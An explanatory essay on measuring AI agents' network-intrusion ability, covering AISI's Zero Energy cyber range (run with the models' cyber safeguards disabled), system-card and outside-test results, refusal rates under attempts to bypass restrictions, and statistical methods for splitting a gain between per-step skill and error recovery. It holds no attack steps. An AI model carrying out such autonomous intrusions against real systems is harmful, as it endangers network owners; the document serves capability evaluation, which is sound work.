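AISI designed the Zero Energy network to remain difficult for longer. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas. The agent had to gain administrative control of the research area. Unlike earlier ranges, the network had no planted route for the agent to find. Security experts reviewed its design. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

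GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, with a twelfth ended by an infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failures don't prove that it lacked a necessary skill. It also matters how those runs ended, because a run that was still making progress at its limit is different from one in which the agent gave up.

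A configuration error made the attack easier than AISI had intended. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agents could reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines on the outside. They still had no login credentials, but AISI treats the starting position as equivalent to an established foothold. All three models had the same advantage, so it does not make the comparison between them unfair, but the results do not measure how well any of them can break in from outside.

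The next version of the range will test both starting points separately. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of runs from outside and 90% of runs from a foothold that AISI supplies. If the footholds it gains itself are as good, it gains one in about 67% of outside runs (0.6 / 0.9). If they are worse, perhaps because it has already used much of its budget, the true rate is higher.

Zero Energy had automated security software but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders. RAND also observed a model using progress that a different model had left on the same system. Evaluators therefore have to restore the whole range before each run. Otherwise, the later model gets an accidental head start that may look like greater skill or persistence.

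Step-by-step analysis is also harder without a known route, because evaluators cannot list every step in advance. They can still define broad checkpoints, such as obtaining the first working credentials or controlling a machine in each area, and measure completion rates between them. These rates would cover different routes, so a drop might mean that the agent chose a harder one.

### What remains measurable when every run succeeds

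The two Astra models may differ in reliability despite their perfect scores. The 95% confidence intervals are about 76–100% for 12 successes in 12 runs and 74–100% for 11 in 11. Distinguishing a 95% success rate from a 99% one, for example, would take hundreds of runs. When success rates are this high, the evaluator will learn more from the resources each run used.

A median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with a median cost of $429 for the older model. Dividing these costs by the median times reported earlier gives about $11 per hour for the newer model and $10 for the older one. Time fell by 64% and cost by 61%. If the two models have similar prices per token, the newer one was faster mainly because it used fewer tokens, not because it produced them more quickly.

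An agent could use fewer tokens in at least three ways. The first is greater skill at each step. If the agent always gets another attempt, it needs an average of 1/q attempts per step, so an increase in q from 0.3 to 0.77 would reduce token use by the observed 61%. The agent could achieve the same saving by abandoning unproductive paths sooner, which is part of persistence, or by writing 61% less in each attempt, which is neither skill nor persistence. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by using the logs to count the attempts at each checkpoint and the tokens used per attempt.

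Evaluators can also reconstruct success rates under smaller limits. About half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs had finished by the median time of 15.4 hours. Counting how many of GPT-6 Astra's runs had finished by then would allow a useful comparison between the models, which both have perfect scores. Repeating this at several limits would show whether the newer model is ahead at all of them or mainly avoids very slow runs.

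The widely reported time of 5 hours and 18 minutes was the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, and the best time tends to improve as the number of runs increases. Comparing this time with another model's median, or with its best of only three runs, would exaggerate the difference.

### What system cards and outside tests disclose

Developers publish many of their security results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find and exploit new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. This rating combines skill and persistence, so a model could newly reach the threshold because it finds flaws it would previously have missed, or because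 it can now keep working without guidance.

Readers who compare models also need to know which versions the developer tested. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions and may differ from those published at launch. Taking one model's score from its own card and the other's from a later card could therefore create a difference unrelated to either model's abilities. Taking both scores from the same card is safer. Cards also change after publication. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a medical benchmark 19 days after release because of a configuration error.

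Safeguards can reverse a comparison between models, because a more capable model might score lower on a range test if it refuses more often. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass its restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Failures caused by refusals don't measure skill or persistence, so a card has to state whether the safeguards were on and how it counts refusals.

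The GPT-5.3-Codex card discussed earlier is unusually helpful because it reports results for separate range scenarios and describes what had stopped previous models. Those descriptions made it possible to identify one gain in skill and one in persistence. However, a list of passed scenarios does not show how reliably a model passes each one or how many attempts it needed along the way.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 222 successes in 410 exploit development runs. This gives a precise success rate, with a 95% interval of about 49–59% if the runs are independent. But the combined total cannot show how much the reminders about the turn budget helped.

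OpenAI also commissions outside tests, such as Irregular's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular published neither the token budgets nor the number of runs, so its percentages are difficult to assess. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of ten multi-stage scenarios, and its average success rate was 59%. If every scenario had the same number of runs, it succeeded 66% of the time in the nine it solved. Sol's average was 27%, but Irregular does not report how many scenarios it solved at least once. The most it can have solved is nine, because GPT-6 Astra solved one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Sol might have succeeded occasionally in all nine or almost always in three. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have solved more scenarios than Sol, solved them more reliably, or both.

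Irregular's other results show that difficulty labels need checking too. On FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and devices, GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the "medium" challenges and 39% of the "hard" ones. Sol also did slightly better on the hard challenges. Irregular had assigned the labels by predicted difficulty, so using them to adjust for harder steps would have made the comparison less accurate.

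More detailed results should be possible for the multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that its benchmark uses attack trees, which show what each operation requires and which operations depend on it. Irregular designed the benchmark partly because models often do well on single tasks but fail to put them in order or fix their own mistakes. For each operation in the tree, Irregular could publish how many runs were able to attempt it, how many succeeded at the first attempt and how many succeeded eventually. Readers could use those counts, with the tokens used and the reason each run stopped, to estimate skill and recovery without seeing sensitive details of the attacks.

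## Dividing a gain between two models

When a newer model, B, completes a range more often than an older model, A, an evaluator can divide the gain between per-step skill (q) and recovery rate (r). The evaluator measures q and r for both models, then uses the retry formula to estimate how often a model with B's skill and A's recovery rate would complete the range, and how often one with A's skill and B's recovery rate would. Comparing these estimates with the real models' completion rates gives the share of the gain to attribute to each factor.

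### The procedure

1. Run both models on the same version of the range, with the same scaffold and token budget.
2. Start each model at every step from a correct state, and take q from its first attempts.
3. Take r from what follows failed attempts in the full runs.
4. Predict each model's end-to-end success from its q and r, and compare the prediction with the observed rate.
5. Divide the gain only if both predictions agree with the results.

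Both models should run in the same scaffold, because the scaffold can affect the result more than the model does. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that when the consulting firm tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap scaffold then closed the gap. In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, so the difference between their scores reflects both the model and the scaffold. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also ran in Claude Code, so comparing them with Opus is fairer.

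The evaluator also has to define what counts as an attempt before reading the logs. If every corrected typing error counts as a new attempt, q falls and r rises, which changes the division even though the agent's behavior is the same.

Some published measures of recovery look like r but are lower. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a judge model found the errors in tool-use runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, and decided whether the agent had later put each one right. It had done so for 18.7% of the erroneous steps. That figure requires the agent to fix the error, whereas r requires only another usable attempt. If c is the share of failed attempts after which the agent eventually completes the step, the retry formula gives:

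r = c / (q + (1 − q)c)

For an agent with q = 0.8 and r = 0.5, c is 44%.

Labeling errors can bias r against one of the models. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at locating the first error in the longest quarter of runs. A more persistent agent produces longer runs, so its runs will probably be labeled less accurately. Human reviewers should therefore check samples of both short and long runs.

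The recovery rate need not rise with skill. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites an older comparison in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%. Comparing r at the same steps is safer than comparing it across all failures, because the stronger model's errors may have been harder.

### A worked example

Over 32 equal steps, suppose A has q = 0.8 and r = 0.5, while B has q = 0.9 and r = 0.8. The retry formula gives four end-to-end success rates:

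| | A's recovery rate (0.5) | B's recovery rate (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A's skill (0.8) | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| B's skill (0.9) | 17.7% | 49.5% |

The total gain is 47.2 percentage points. Changing skill first raises success from 2.3% to 17.7%, which is 33% of the gain, while changing it last raises success from 21.0% to 49.5%, which is 60%. Averaging each factor's share over the two orders, a method known as the Shapley value, attributes 47% of the gain to skill and 53% to recovery.

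The order matters because the effects of skill and recovery multiply. A run ends at a step only if an attempt fails and no usable attempt follows. Rearranging the retry formula gives the odds of completing a step:

p / (1 − p) = q / (1 − q) × 1 / (1 − r)

The odds of completing a step are 4 × 2, or 8 to 1, for A and 9 × 5, or 45 to 1, for B. The completion rate for the whole chain is the product of the completion rates of its 32 steps. With A's recovery rate, even an agent with B's skill loses about 5% of its remaining runs at every step, so the extra skill raises the chain's completion rate by only 15 percentage points. With B's recovery rate, the same extra skill raises it by 29 points.

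The effect of the order depends on the length of the chain:

| Steps | Skill's share if changed first | Skill's share if changed last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 29% | 47% |
| 18 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 32 | 33% | 60% | 47% |
| 64 | 13% | 82% | 47% |

Either improvement alone removes most of the failures on a single step, so adding the other helps little, but neither is enough alone on a long chain. The average barely changes because skill accounts for 47% of the rise in log-odds at each step, regardless of the order or chain length.

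A report should still give the range, because its two ends measure different things and the average measures neither. The share when skill changes first is the gain from better skill alone. On the 64-step chain, better skill alone would have raised success only from 0.05% to 3%. The share when skill changes last is what B would lose if it had only A's skill.

### Methods from economics and demography

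The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa treated the same problem in 1955, and economists introduced the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition for it in 1973. The method divides a difference between two groups by source. For example, one hospital may have a higher death rate than another because its patients are sicker or because its care is worse. The analyst estimates what the first hospital's death rate would be if it treated the second one's patients, which corresponds to one of the two imaginary models in the worked example. Starting from the other hospital gives a different answer, which economists call the index number problem.

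Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, showed that this choice can reverse a conclusion. They studied deaths among intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate. With women as the reference group, differences in condition on admission added 2.1 percentage points to men's death rate relative to women's. With men as the reference group, the same differences seemed to lower it by 0.7 points, a result that was not statistically significant. Across 139 subsets of the data, the sign reversed in 27 with a linear model and 76 with a more complex one, although most reversals were not significant. They recommend always reporting both directions and criticize averaging the two because it hides any disagreement in sign.

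The sign cannot reverse in the retry formula, because raising q or r never lowers the chance of success. It could reverse on a real range with a shared token budget, where an agent that retries more may use up its tokens on a dead end.

Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, gives a rule for any quantity F that depends on two factors. Applied to q and r, it is:

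effect of skill = ½[F(q_B, r_A) − F(q_A, r_A)] + ½[F(q_B, r_B) − F(q_A, r_B)]

This rule averages the results from the two orders. In one of Das Gupta's examples, the gap in mean earnings between Black and white men in the United States in 1980, it attributes 74.6% of the gap to how much earners made and the rest to the proportion of men who had earnings. The two orders separately give 69% and 80% for the first share, a much narrower range than in the intrusion example.

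The interaction is the part of the gain that appears only when both factors change, and the rule splits it equally between them. Das Gupta argues that this simplifies the picture without changing conclusions about which factor matters more. That is reasonable for the manual's comparison of US birth rates in 1940 and 1988, where the interaction was less than 1% of the change. In the intrusion example, the interaction is 28% of the gain, and skill contributes less than recovery if skill changes first but more if it changes last. Das Gupta also warns that the effects are not necessarily causal.

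The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides what a group of players earns together. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, used it as a general framework for dividing inequality among its sources. According to Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, it is the only method with all of these properties:

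- The shares add up to the whole.
- They do not depend on the order of the factors.
- A factor that never affects the result gets nothing.
- The shares follow linearly from the outcome, so doubling the outcome doubles every share.

These properties make the average a consistent convention, but they do not make it a better description of what either improvement would do alone.

Another option is to leave the interaction undivided. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) presents the economist Martin Biewen's argument for this, and compares the interaction to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. In the intrusion example, skill alone adds 15.4 points, recovery alone adds 18.7, and the combination adds another 13.1. These numbers require no assumption about order, and readers can use them to calculate the range and the average, so they are probably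 the best figures to publish.

### Carrying sampling error through

The evaluator estimates q and r from a limited number of runs, so the shares need intervals too. The simplest way to get them is to resample the data. From ten full runs of A, a program draws ten at random, allowing repeats. It does the same with B's runs and with the staged starts at each step, then recalculates q, r, the four success rates and the shares. After 1,000 repetitions, the number Quintero and colleagues used, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate interval.

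The program has to draw whole runs, because attempts within a run are correlated and drawing them separately would make the interval too narrow. If the evaluation covers several networks, the program should draw the networks first and then the runs within each. With only ten runs, the interval may still be too narrow, because the program can't draw kinds of runs that did not occur.

Ten runs can often show a gain. In the worked example, a typical result would be no successes for A and five for B, a difference that would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the models were equally good. Real results are often closer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, while the best models did so in six and seven. By the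 same test, a difference as large as one against seven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, and one against six about 6%. The scores of six and seven provide no evidence of a difference between the best two models.

Dividing the gain takes far more data. In the worked example, ten full runs of A would contain about 20 failed attempts, and ten of B about 25. The standard error of r would be 11 points for A and eight for B. Even with 20 staged starts at every step, which would make q accurate to within a few points, the 95% interval for skill's average share would run from under 30% to about 90%, so ten runs cannot show which factor contributed more. With 100 full runs of each model, the interval would be roughly 33% to 59%. These approximate calculations ignore correlation within runs, so the real intervals would be wider.

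More runs do not help if the scores are all or nothing, as in AISI's Zero Energy results, where the older model always failed and the two newer models always succeeded. If either better skill or better recovery would have been enough on its own, whichever is changed first accounts for the whole gain and the other for none of it. The evaluator would need results between these extremes, such as completion rates at intermediate checkpoints or success under a smaller budget.

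### Chains with unequal steps

In a real chain, every step has its own q and r. Treating each as a separate factor would give a 32-step chain 64 factors, and the Shapley value would require success rates for 2^64 combinations. Audoly and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by grouping factors. The evaluator changes all the q values together and all the r values together, so the calculation again needs only four success rates.

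Averaging q across the steps instead can badly distort the division, because it hides the kind of bottleneck that *LEAD* (2026) describes, a single step that a model consistently gets wrong. Suppose A in the worked example can never complete one of the 32 steps, and nothing else changes. Its success is then zero at any recovery rate. Skill accounts for 36% of the gain if it changes first and 100% if it changes last, an average of 68%. But A's mean q falls only from 0.8 to 0.775, and an evaluator who used that mean would give skill an average share of 51%. A's predicted success would be 1.3%, so ten failures in ten runs would not reveal the mistake.

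An evaluator can rarely estimate r separately for each of 32 steps, because ten runs of A contain fewer failed attempts than the chain has steps. As a compromise, the evaluator can group similar steps, such as those that involve lateral movement, and estimate one r for each group. The evaluator can then repeat the division with different groupings and report how much the shares change.

It also helps to find which steps produced the gain before asking why. Das Gupta applies the general method to a similar chain, the share of women with a given number of children who have another, and compares two generations step by step. The calculation is simpler for an intrusion because the logarithm of end-to-end success is the sum of the logarithms of the step completion rates. Each step therefore contributes ln(p_B / p_A) to the improvement in that logarithm, regardless of the order in which the steps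 are considered. If two or three steps account for most of the total, the evaluator can concentrate the staged starts and log reviews there.

### When the predictions do not match

Comparing predicted and observed success is informative only because q comes from staged starts. If q and r both came from the full runs, the prediction for a chain of equal steps would match the observed rate almost automatically.

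With few runs, even a model that fits poorly may pass the test. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed the attack in one of ten runs. A constant completion rate per step that produced this average would give a 25% chance of completing the attack, and an agent with that chance would succeed at most once in ten runs about a quarter of the time. Kimi K3's single success therefore neither supports nor contradicts the assumption of equal steps. The test is stricter if it compares the whole distribution of end points, not only the number of complete attacks.

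If success is clearly lower than predicted, the agent may be losing information it needs, or its later attempts at a step may succeed less often than the first. For example, the models that lost accuracy in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task were almost perfect when each turn stood alone. The recovery rate would not capture such a loss. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but when no error prompted them, they overlooked details they had read much earlier. Those agents could have a high r and still be poor at keeping track of a long run.

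The evaluator can add this loss as another factor, k, which is the first-attempt success rate within full runs divided by the rate from staged starts. For a fair comparison, both rates have to cover the same steps. Suppose that k is 0.9 for A and 0.98 for B, that it applies to every attempt, and that q and r are the same as before. A now succeeds in 0.3% of runs and B in 43%. Because k and r are both parts of persistence, the evaluator changes them together:

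| | A's persistence | B's persistence |
|---|---|---|
| A's skill | 0.3% | 18.0% |
| B's skill | 2.9% | 43.0% |

Skill accounts for 6% of the gain if it changes first and 59% if it changes last, an average of 32%. An evaluator who took q from first attempts in the full runs would mistake the improvement in k for skill and put the average at 54%.

If success is higher than predicted, the likely causes include alternative routes, useful information from failed attempts, and variation between good and bad runs. An evaluator who cannot identify the cause should report the gain without dividing it.

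Even when the predictions for A and B match their results well, the evaluator has not observed either of the imaginary models. An experiment can approximate one of them. In the worked example, half of A's failed attempts lead to no further usable attempt. If the evaluator restores the correct state after a randomly chosen 60% of those, A's effective recovery rate rises from 0.5 to B's rate of 0.8, and A should complete about 21% of its runs. If the result is very different, the formula does not describe how A's skill and recovery combine, and the division is unreliable even though both original predictions matched.

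### Judging a published claim

Published explanations of a gain are usually much less specific than this procedure requires. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, says METR attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to better reliability and error recovery rather than to raw reasoning or tool use alone. But an agent can become more reliable by failing fewer first attempts, which is a gain in skill, so this explanation does not separate skill from persistence. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra have a different problem, because the isolated challenges were not the steps of the multi-stage scenarios and two of the three scores had already reached 100%.

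These questions will expose most weak claims:

- Did both models have the same scaffold, token budget, safeguards and version of the range?
- Did the evaluators define checkpoints and attempts before they looked at the results?
- Does the evidence about skill come from first attempts at the range's own steps, from a correct state, with scores below 100%?
- Does the evidence about persistence come from what agents did after failures or how well they kept track of information, and not just from longer runs?
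- How did the evaluators count refusals, exhausted budgets and technical faults?
- Do the estimates reproduce both models' end-to-end success and the steps at which their runs ended?
- Does the claim give skill's share for both orders, or only one percentage?
- How many full runs does it rest on, and does its interval come from resampling whole runs?
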